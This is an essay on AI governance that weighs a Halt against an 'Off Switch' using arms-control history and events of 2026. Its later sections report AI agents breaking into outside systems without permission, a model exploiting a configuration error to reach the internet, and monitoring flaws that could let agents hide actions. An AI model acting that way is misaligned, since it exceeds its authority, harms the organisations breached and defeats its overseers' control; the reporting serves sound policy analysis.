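David Collingridge described the underlying problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change its course but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive.

One argument for waiting is that regulators who act early have poor information and may restrict the wrong thing. MIRI's limits, for example, cover training, but some models do better when they use more computation to answer a question, which a training limit does not restrict. A mistaken Halt would also deprive people of better medicines and other benefits, perhaps for decades. Waiting may allow time to develop better verification tools. It may also make an agreement more durable, because governments that have seen the danger themselves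 are less likely to abandon a treaty than governments that signed because of a forecast.

The case against waiting for evidence of danger is that the evidence may come from a disaster. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability, so a plan to stop just in time could easily act too late. Meanwhile, states may build secret data centres and chips will spread.

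Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. He advised people to prefer choices they could easily correct if they proved wrong. An Off Switch fits this advice better than either an immediate Halt or doing nothing, because governments can build the capacity first and decide whether to use it later. Fist and colleagues take a similar view of milder measures. They are not certain that slowing the automation of AI research would do more good than harm, but they believe their preferred way to do it will be impossible without preparation now. They favour steps that would have few downsides, or be useful anyway, if the dangers never appeared.

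Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI development has a 20 per cent chance of ending in disaster unless governments stop it. The disaster would cause a loss of 100 units, a Halt would cause a loss of 30, and building an Off Switch would cause a loss of 2.

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Halt now | 30 |
| Wait without preparing, and be unable to stop a disaster | 20 |
| Build the switch, if the warning comes in time and the switch works | 8 |
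| Build the switch, with only an even chance of that | 15 |

Building the Off Switch has a lower expected loss than doing nothing if it has at least a one-in-seven chance of working in time. But if the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, a switch with an even chance of success has an expected loss of 34.5, compared with 30 for an immediate Halt. So people who think disaster is likely and warnings are unreliable have good reason to want a Halt now, while those who think the danger is small or distant can still support an Off Switch.

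Sceptics might hesitate to build the switch because the 2 units leave out the risk that a government will abuse its control of compute, and because campaigners for a Halt will press the government to use the switch as soon as it exists. They could reasonably ask for limits first, such as control by several countries and published conditions for its use. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, whose author is unsure that a slowdown will ever be desirable, discusses such conditions as tripwires.

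Some parts of an Off Switch carry little of this risk. A confidential register of who owns large numbers of AI chips would help against smuggling even if no Halt ever came, and it wouldn't give anyone the power to turn anything off. If governments start one now, they can record most new chips as factories sell them, rather than having to search five years from now for millions of chips that have since changed hands.

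## What earlier cases of restraint and reversal show

No government has tried to halt a technology much like AI, so the closest evidence comes from weapons and industrial chemicals. States have chosen not to build atomic bombs, scrapped battleships, renounced biological weapons and stopped making gases that damaged the ozone layer. These cases help show whether restraint can still work after a technology has spread, what changes the incentives of those involved, and how often anyone gives up what they already have.

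### One holder and no agreement

In 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. If restraint were always easiest before a technology spreads, it should have succeeded then.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a plan that American officials and scientists drew up in 1946. The planners rejected a ban policed by inspectors because they expected national rivalries and continual disputes over which atomic work was acceptable. They wanted an international body to control the world's uranium and thorium, including the mines, so that no state could start a bomb programme without it.

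The United States took a version of this plan to the United Nations, offering to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union demanded that it destroy them first, and the talks failed. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads a philanthropic programme on nuclear weapons, argues in the magazine Asterisk that neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. Andrei Gromyko, who later became Soviet foreign minister, was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb, and said Stalin knew that Truman would not either.

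Truman also overestimated how long the American lead would last. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he insisted that the Soviets would never develop a bomb. A 1949 American intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date, and the first Soviet test came within months of the report. A government that expects its lead to last has little reason to trade it away. Restraint in 1946 required agreement from very few countries, but the United States had a monopoly to lose and the Soviet Union was determined to catch up.

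### A shared interest in keeping others out

From the 1950s, about a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons, among them Sweden, Canada and Australia. Meanwhile, the United States was spreading civilian nuclear technology through its Atoms for Peace programme. Asterisk cites a survey of forecasts made between 1949 and 1964, which found that an overwhelming majority treated further spread as inevitable.

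In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. A secret study behind his warning named eight candidates for the next ten years and predicted that many more would follow as costs fell by a factor of two to five. Sytsma makes the same kind of argument about AI. Of the study's eight candidates, only China and Israel had the bomb by 1973. India and South Africa built it later, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did.

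The United States and the Soviet Union were still bitter rivals, but neither wanted more nuclear states. Serious negotiations between them began in 1965 and led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and received help with civilian nuclear power. States that had tested nuclear weapons promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, with no deadline, and not to share weapons technology. The superpowers could keep their arsenals, so the treaty was far easier for them to accept than the 1946 plan.

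The Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first. France and China stayed out, as did several states with active weapons programmes. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and the CIA listed ten more countries that might follow. Exporting countries responded by agreeing which nuclear goods they would sell only under inspection, and the United States renewed its promises to protect its allies.

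Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have acquired nuclear weapons since India's first test in 1974. Six states built them in the 22 years from 1945 to 1967, and only four more have done so in the nearly six decades since. South Africa later gave its weapons up, which leaves nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

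### Why most countries never built the bomb

Robichaud argues that most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks of nuclear weapons and decided against them. It is harder to say how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty, security guarantees, great-power pressure and cost each contributed to that decision.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) helped neighbours reassure one another. All 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean also eventually joined a separate 1967 treaty that made the region a nuclear-free zone. But the states that didn't want a bomb were the most willing to sign, so the large number of members is not evidence that the NPT changed their minds. Inspectors also missed some secret work. In the 1990s they learned that Romania and North Korea had extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a weapons programme.

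Sceptics give most of the credit to security guarantees. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that American power did far more than the treaty, because most allies stopped short of building weapons once they believed the United States would defend them. This probably explains much of Germany's and Japan's restraint. But Britain and France built bombs despite their alliance with the United States, and neutral Sweden gave up its plans without a formal guarantee.

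The great powers also used pressure. The Soviet Union suppressed the nuclear ambitions of its Warsaw Pact allies, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up theirs in the 1970s. Force has a more mixed record, which matters for proposals to deter AI projects by sabotage. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had a secret nuclear programme ten years later. After the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and 2026, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors and barred them from the damaged sites, according to *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении* in the Russian magazine Profile.

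Cost did not stop the most determined governments from building nuclear weapons. Pakistan and North Korea were poor, and the Pakistani leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said his people would "eat grass or leaves" if they had to. Export controls made the weapons more expensive and slower to build, which would matter most to a government that was only mildly interested.

Robichaud suggests that a norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered even more than guarantees, controls and pressure. He may be right, but it is hard to tell a government that is ashamed to build a bomb from one that does not need it. For American allies, guarantees and pressure seem to have mattered most. The treaty probably did more for countries that mainly feared their neighbours, because it let them see that their neighbours were holding back too.

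Fewer countries have acquired the bomb since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty than forecasters at the time expected, which was a dozen or more. The treaty may not explain the whole difference, because the forecasts may have been too gloomy. Free Beacon calls the treaty a failure because four more countries have acquired the bomb since its ratification, but this compares the result with a world with no new nuclear states instead of with the forecasts. The count is also slightly off, because it includes Israel, whose first bomb Asterisk dates to 1967, before the treaty, and omits South Africa.

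Countries also have to keep working to maintain this restraint. The treaty has 191 parties, but their review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). Only North Korea has used the exit clause, in 2003. By November 2026, Iran was openly debating whether to withdraw too, though its foreign ministry said it had not decided.

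### Weapons that states gave up

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons, six in all, and then given them up. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ended the programme and had the bombs dismantled before he revealed it in 1993. Cuban troops had left Angola, the Soviet threat had faded and the government wanted to end its isolation. Critics suspect that it also didn't want to leave nuclear weapons to a black majority government. Arming was therefore reversible with some effort, and there was little hysteresis, because South Africa disarmed once its reasons for arming had gone. It kept the enriched uranium, under inspection.

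Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had Soviet nuclear weapons on their soil when the Soviet Union collapsed. Ukraine's arsenal was nominally the third largest in the world, but Moscow kept control of the launch codes. By the end of 1996, all three countries had sent the warheads to Russia in return for economic help and security assurances. The number of potential nuclear states fell only because an existing nuclear power took the weapons back.

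Ukraine's experience since then will probably make other governments warier of giving up a strategic technology in exchange for a promise. In 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Russia and Belarus also say that Russian nuclear weapons are now back in Belarus, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

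The superpowers also cut their own arsenals, but only after building far more weapons than they needed. When the Cold War ended, they were targeting each other with 57,000 nuclear weapons. In January 2026, the world had about 12,187 warheads, almost four-fifths fewer. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that once each side could survive an attack and strike back, an extra warhead was of little use.

Some of these cuts began without a treaty. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev responded with similar cuts about a week later. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) recommends a similar Cold War idea for AI, in which rivals reduce tension through reciprocal steps. This approach suits a trust dilemma because each step risks little and gives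 the other side some evidence of good faith. But the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and SIPRI expects the number of nuclear weapons worldwide to start rising again.

### Battleships, germs and refrigerators

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan had the three largest navies and were planning battleships that their taxpayers had little wish to pay for. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they accepted a ratio of 5:5:3 in battleship tonnage, with smaller shares for France and Italy, the other two major naval powers. They stopped most new construction for ten years and scrapped dozens of ships, some of them half built. The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships take years to build and are hard to hide.

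Competition moved to cruisers and aircraft carriers. Japanese nationalists resented Japan's smaller share, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and the following year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. The treaty had held for about 14 years and made leading powers give up ships they already owned, but it failed once a member no longer accepted its assigned share.

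The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further by banning a whole class of weapons. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, and it destroyed its stocks. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the major powers could give up these weapons because nuclear weapons were a better substitute. British analysts thought biological weapons would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of a hydrogen bomb. The signatories did not believe verification was possible, so they left it out of the treaty.

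The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built up a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. A programme that large is hard to reconcile with the idea that nuclear weapons had made biological ones redundant. Soviet planners may have seen uses for biological weapons that nuclear weapons did not cover, or believed that the Americans were cheating as well. Without inspections, neither side could easily dispel such a suspicion.

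The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, so it allows a vaccine factory but not a weapons factory with similar equipment. A rule against dangerous uses of AI would likewise leave ordinary uses legal, but violations would be hard to detect because permitted and banned work can look alike.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were already in millions of homes in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and in 1985 scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. DuPont, the largest producer, had fought regulation, but in 1986 it supported international limits, expecting to sell the replacements.

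Governments first agreed to halve their use of CFCs, then tightened the agreement to a nearly complete phase-out. Poorer countries received extra time and money, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed outside the agreement. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring gases in the air, which would not work for a secret AI training run. In 2018, they reported unexpected emissions of one banned gas and later traced much of the increase to eastern China, after which the emissions fell.

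### Does the nuclear comparison fit AI?

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that the nuclear comparison is misleading for three reasons. First, AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the civilian economy, whereas nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy. Second, AI has no input that governments can withhold as effectively as the plutonium or enriched uranium that nuclear programmes need. Third, possessing even an old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of an AI system rises gradually with its performance.

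They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can do without. They doubt that chips meet this condition and, like Sytsma, conclude that export controls can only delay proliferation. Horowitz and Kahn would rather update the bodies that already regulate medicines, aviation and telecommunications.

The point about civilian use is right, but it is a weaker objection to a narrow regime than to a broad one. Nuclear non-proliferation concentrated on the materials and plants that could produce bomb fuel, and did not try to abolish power stations. An AI regime could likewise restrict the largest training runs and let hospitals and schools keep the models they have. The nuclear precedent is only partly reassuring, though, because the NPT allows civilian fuel-making, so a state can come within what Robichaud calls "a screw's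 turn" of a bomb without breaking the rules.

Emery-Xu and colleagues disagree with Horowitz and Kahn about whether governments can control the key input. Emery-Xu and colleagues think AI's physical infrastructure may be easier to regulate than nuclear technology was, because so few companies can make advanced chips. Both views could be correct at different times. A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as it did in 1945, but the compute needed for a given AI capability falls several-fold each year. Chips may therefore be a better control point than fissile material at first but a worse one a decade later. This falling requirement seems a more serious difference between AI and nuclear technology than the breadth of AI's civilian uses.

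Because AI becomes more valuable gradually, there is no single obvious line to forbid, but a country slightly behind also has less reason to panic. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, though they call this unproven. Since superintelligence is what many supporters of a halt fear, the argument about gradual value applies mainly to the AI that exists now. Aviation standards work partly because a country can refuse to let an unsafe airline land, but that power gives it no leverage over a secret military project.

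Another difference is that governments owned and closely guarded nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI. McNamara worries that the safest choice will not always be the most profitable. Emery-Xu and colleagues see an opportunity in private ownership, because courts can fine companies, while states often break treaties. They also warn that this opportunity may not last, because negotiating over AI could make governments notice how far behind the companies they are and try to catch up.

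### Non-proliferation with norms of use

Emery-Xu and colleagues still think a regime they call "NPT+", modelled on the NPT, may have to be the foundation of AI governance. A few states would keep advanced AI, agree on norms for using it, and try to stop its spread. In compensation, everyone else would receive benefits such as access to models that run on the holders' servers.

Proponents of non-proliferation mainly argue that powerful states might accept it. It protects the advantage of states that already have the technology, and cheating matters less than it would under a disarmament agreement between rivals, because the tenth nuclear state changes the balance of power much less than the first. Governments can also monitor goods crossing borders without inspecting everything their rivals do at home.

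They list three obstacles. First, excluded countries resent the rules, and companies in the leading countries want to sell to them. Second, great powers tend to excuse their friends. Third, monitoring is difficult, probably more so for AI than for nuclear technology, except perhaps for chips. Success can make the first obstacle worse, since a regime that reduces the danger also weakens the reason to accept its burdens. After the Cold War, Western countries replaced their strict controls on exports to the communist bloc with a looser arrangement.

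The AI equivalent of the promise not to share nuclear technology would be an agreement between the United States and China to stop their companies from publishing the weights of dangerous models. Both governments might gain, because open-weight models also help terrorists and criminals who threaten them. But Chinese developers win users around the world by publishing their models' weights, so China would give up more than the nuclear powers did in 1968.

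Free Beacon doubts that the United States could offer the guarantees such a treaty needs. In its view, no sane leader would give up advanced cyber-defence tools and hope that somebody else would punish an attacker. A promise of access to American models might partly address this concern, although the June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that such access can end suddenly.

Emery-Xu and colleagues say NPT+ works best if the risks level off, so that the remaining holders no longer gain by cutting corners. Nuclear weapons came close to this once both superpowers could retaliate, but AI shows no sign of it yet. NPT+ could therefore help against misuse, but it would do little to stop a leading developer from losing control of its own system. Its supporters accept this, and say that if the risks do not level off, the world would need verified limits on development or an international monopoly.

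### Has late restraint worked?

| Case | How far it had spread | What the parties gave up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for atomic control, 1946 | One state had the bomb | Nothing | Failed |
| NPT, 1968 | Five declared nuclear states, plus Israel | The right to build a bomb, for states without one | Four more states built one, and one of them disarmed |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Five large navies | Dozens of ships and years of building | Collapsed after about 14 years |
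| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Several states had run programmes | American stocks, but not the Soviet programme | Still in force, after a huge violation |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Use throughout the industrial world | CFCs, in exchange for substitutes | Nearly complete phase-out |

Restraint has worked even after a technology had spread widely. The number of parties that had the technology seems to have mattered less than what each would lose by giving it up. The 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed even though only the United States had nuclear weapons, while the Montreal Protocol succeeded in restricting ozone-depleting chemicals that were used all over the world.

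A halt at the frontier has weaker support in history than limits on spread. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. The Washington treaty is the hardest case for this claim, because it limited battleships, the most prized weapons of their day. They could reply that cruisers, submarines and carriers were partial substitutes. But almost any weapon that states have given up can look replaceable afterwards, so the claim is hard to test. Their finding should lower confidence in a halt, but it doesn't rule one out.

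Scientists have occasionally stopped work on a technology before it spread. In the mid-1970s, biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. They always meant to resume, and the rules helped them do so. People who would have refused a ban accepted a temporary pause with a clear way to end it.

Robichaud is encouraged that nuclear rules became stronger after warnings such as India's test and the discovery of Iraq's programme. But this took about three decades, and the nuclear taboo had grown out of the destruction of two cities. Open-weight AI models trail the frontier by months, so a regime that strengthened this slowly would be too late for many dangerous capabilities.

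None of these cases took away a capability that civilians already used widely without giving them a replacement. The Montreal Protocol phased out the CFCs used in refrigerators, but substitutes let people keep refrigerating their food. The nuclear regime mostly persuaded states not to acquire weapons they did not have, which is closer to stopping the next generation of AI models than to withdrawing the present one. A government that tried to take useful open-weight models away from millions of people without offering anything as good would have no precedent to follow.

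## Whether the events of 2026 have shifted the race

Before 2026, nothing had disturbed the AI race enough to test whether it would return to its course. Then AI agents from four American companies broke into real computer systems without permission, and two leading developers paused some of their work. President Trump, who had long resisted regulation of AI, told reporters that he and China's leader had agreed on "joint guardrails". If rapid proliferation is an attractor, there should be signs that the race began returning to its earlier course in the months that followed.

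### Critical junctures and warning shots

Political scientists use the term "critical juncture" for a short period when choices matter far more than usual. A shock weakens whatever normally keeps policy in place, and for a while people can adopt options that had seemed hopeless. The new arrangement then gains staff, money and supporters, so it tends to last long after the shock has faded.

For example, Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts, and members of Congress proposed stricter rules for auditors. The toughest version made little progress until June 2002, when a second company, WorldCom, admitted that its accounts were wrong by billions of dollars. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act the next month, and American companies still have to follow it.

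A critical juncture can also end with a return to the old course. This makes lock-in hard to test, because the result is the same whether the alternatives were impossible or narrowly defeated.

People who worry about AI often hope for a warning shot, an incident that does limited harm but reveals a much larger danger. India's 1974 nuclear test worked roughly this way, since it led nuclear exporters to tighten their rules. But people can also respond to a warning shot by fixing the fault and carrying on. If a new car's brakes fail on a test track, the maker will fix them. It will stop building faster cars only if it concludes that no brakes could hold them. An incident may even speed up a race, because a system that can break into a well-defended company looks both dangerous and useful to a government.

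It is best to decide what would count as a shift before looking at the outcome. A shift could be a binding limit on frontier development that companies could not drop when it became inconvenient, restraint that outsiders could check, or a pause that continued after engineers had fixed the fault that prompted it. The race would have returned to its earlier course if training resumed once the immediate problem was fixed, new commitments covered how companies monitor their models but not how capable they make them, and governments still treated speed as an advantage. These tests concern vertical growth, so they do not cover new limits on who can buy AI chips, which would be horizontal restraint.

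### AI agents in other people's systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. Nine days later, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists these incidents and several others. In August, Meta blamed a misconfigured security test for a break-in by its Muse model. In September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had got into three companies in May.

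The research group Transluce then reported attempts to hack a Canadian government website. The tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

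Several of these break-ins began in tests where the model's task was to attack something, which makes them less alarming than if an agent had started hacking unprompted. This also made the problem look like one of containment, which engineers can work on without slowing anything else. But within a few months, four companies had failed to contain their models, so carelessness at one company doesn't explain the failures well. The incidents are good evidence that developers could not reliably confine the models they already had, but weaker evidence about what a much more capable model would do.

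Officials also disagreed about how serious the warnings were. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged immediate upgrades to encryption standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. That same week, the White House repeated its assessment that the companies' discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Both may be right, since encryption takes years to replace and the work has to start before the danger arrives. But politicians could cite the White House to justify waiting or the NSA to justify acting.

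### What the pauses covered

OpenAI and Anthropic had both suspended some work during the summer. OpenAI's clearest pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October, which it announced on 23 October. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dated the original incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted eleven days at most.

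Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system for supervising its agents. They found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, The Straits Times reported. Such a review is a step towards verified restraint, although these reviewers checked how well OpenAI supervised its agents, not whether it had stopped training.

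On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. Giving up a product is a real sacrifice for a company, and it keeps the model away from people who might misuse it. But it does much less to slow frontier development, because the company can still learn from the model or use it to help build the next one. Three days after the halt, OpenAI was again training its most capable models.

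OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, describes the September pause as a real competitive setback. OpenAI has an interest in making that setback look large, and nobody else seems to have measured what competitors gained. Even a gain of the full eleven days would be hard to detect, because a follower is typically months behind.

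The September pause was more like a temporary stop for repairs than a withdrawal from the race, so OpenAI's return is only weak evidence of pressure from competitors. If OpenAI had wanted to pause for longer but resumed because a rival was catching up, that would have been direct evidence of the restoring force that an attractor needs. OpenAI said it resumed because it had fixed the flaws. Competition may well have influenced how soon it judged the repairs good enough, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell.

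### Anthropic slows down without an incident

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reported that Altman promised OpenAI would match that commitment. Musk, who runs xAI, posted that Amodei was right. Approval on social media isn't binding, but even non-binding statements can help a little in a trust dilemma.

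On 30 November, Amodei went further and announced that Anthropic would delay its next frontier model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the first and largest stage of training would start in January instead of November, at least six weeks late. More than 100 technical staff would move from work that advances the frontier to projects such as alignment (making a model behave as people intend). Amodei said the delay was not a response to any particular incident.

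This slowdown is the best evidence that something changed in 2026. The company slowed down months after the summer's alarm, with no fault to repair before it could resume. Nine months earlier, it had dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, and only eleven days earlier, its shares had begun trading in an offering that raised $81 billion. Roussel and colleagues left this kind of middle option between racing and pausing out of their model.

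Six weeks is a small delay. A rival four months behind, which is Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models, would still be about two and a half months behind if it kept going at full speed while Anthropic lost the full six weeks. Anthropic could therefore accept the delay without trusting anyone. It may also recover some of the lost time later in training, in which case the delay would hardly affect the release date. To stop for a year, however, it would need assurances about its rivals that nobody has yet provided.

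### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team would check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor would then test the controls, and a board committee would oversee the auditor's findings.

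The accord has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency. Trump called it "morally binding" and has described his approach as self-policing. In December, his officials and the companies added deadlines. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

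Outside audits could be valuable, because today a developer often decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. If an auditor found that a company could not control its models, the board would have difficulty ignoring it, and a later law could make the same audits compulsory. But the accord does not limit what a company may train or how fast, so a developer could comply fully while doubling the size of its training runs every few months.

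The accord might last. If the alarm fades and audits become routine, companies will be able to cite them as proof that a stronger law is unnecessary. But the accord could also end as self-policing in accounting did. Accounting firms had audited themselves and one another for years, until a second scandal after Enron was enough to end the practice. Another serious AI incident while companies are officially policing themselves would embarrass the people who promised that self-policing would work.

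### Talks with China

In late September, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a dialogue on superintelligence and meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries had established the dialogue and were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. The Russian state outlet Sputnik also reported that he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). It is unclear whether the formal exchange took place on time.

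Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Trump told reporters that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi would set up guardrails together. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account did promise greater cooperation on AI.

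A channel for warnings could prevent a misunderstanding, for example if a runaway American agent attacked a Chinese power company and Beijing took it for an act of war, but it does not slow anyone's research. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, five years before they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a modest start does not prove that the effort has failed. But five years is a long time in AI development, and in 1963 neither side was asking the other to stop improving its weapons.

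In other statements that month, however, Trump promised to keep pushing for data centres in the United States and, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, rejected any international regulation that would control or stifle superintelligence. He may be willing to accept rules he negotiates himself with Xi but not rules from an international body. That would leave room for an agreement between the two countries, although it is hard to see how guardrails could limit frontier AI without stifling its development.

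### Tighter controls on chips

The firmest new rules of 2026 concern hardware. In December 2025, the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how policy then tightened. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. A week later, it put export restrictions on seven companies, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer accused of helping restricted chips reach China.

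Members of both parties wanted to add stricter controls to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips. American voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. Unlike the accord, these rules are binding. The chip rules could slow horizontal proliferation, but American developers can still buy as many chips as they can power.

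Chip controls could also make an agreement with China harder to reach. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures days before the summit. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes a Chinese government trying to stop a spiral of export curbs while keeping good relations with Trump. If Roussel and colleagues are right, a modest American lead already makes a mutual pause harder to start. A government that has just lost access to chips also has reason to suspect that a freeze is meant to keep it behind. But Beijing might accept limits on its models in exchange for fewer curbs. Chip controls and an agreement could support each other if Washington were willing to bargain over chips, but a permanent ban would leave it with less to offer.

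### Bills that could make limits binding

Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and a Republican colleague introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It would create something like the domestic Off Switch that Barnett and Scher want. In late November, the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The maximum fine comes to $7.3 billion a year, less than 4 per cent of what Alphabet plans to invest in 2026, so a determined company could afford to pay it for some time.

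A bigger weakness is that the bill's definitions might not have covered the incident that prompted it. The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train, that a company offers to others, and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A new model also seems to fall outside the bill, because it has no earnings from the previous year.

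Hashim, Irwin and Ford, writing in the newsletter Transformer, think the strongest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill with supporters in both parties. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the Commerce Department could block the release of a dangerous model. The department's AI centre could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or the resources that go into its models. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to address the pace of development directly. This would be a binding vertical limit of the kind the criteria require.

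Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the power to issue emergency orders would come almost at once. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls about fivefold in 18 months. At a sixfold annual rate, it falls almost fifteenfold. A resource limit that seemed strict when the bill passed might therefore be quite loose by the time it took effect, unless officials could adjust it.

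The politics have become more favourable since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). From January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But if Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would require two-thirds of both chambers, including about 30 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators even if every Democrat voted for it. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) also expects legislation to be difficult to pass, because Congress moves slowly and Trump resists anything that could hinder the industry.

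### Three readings of the year

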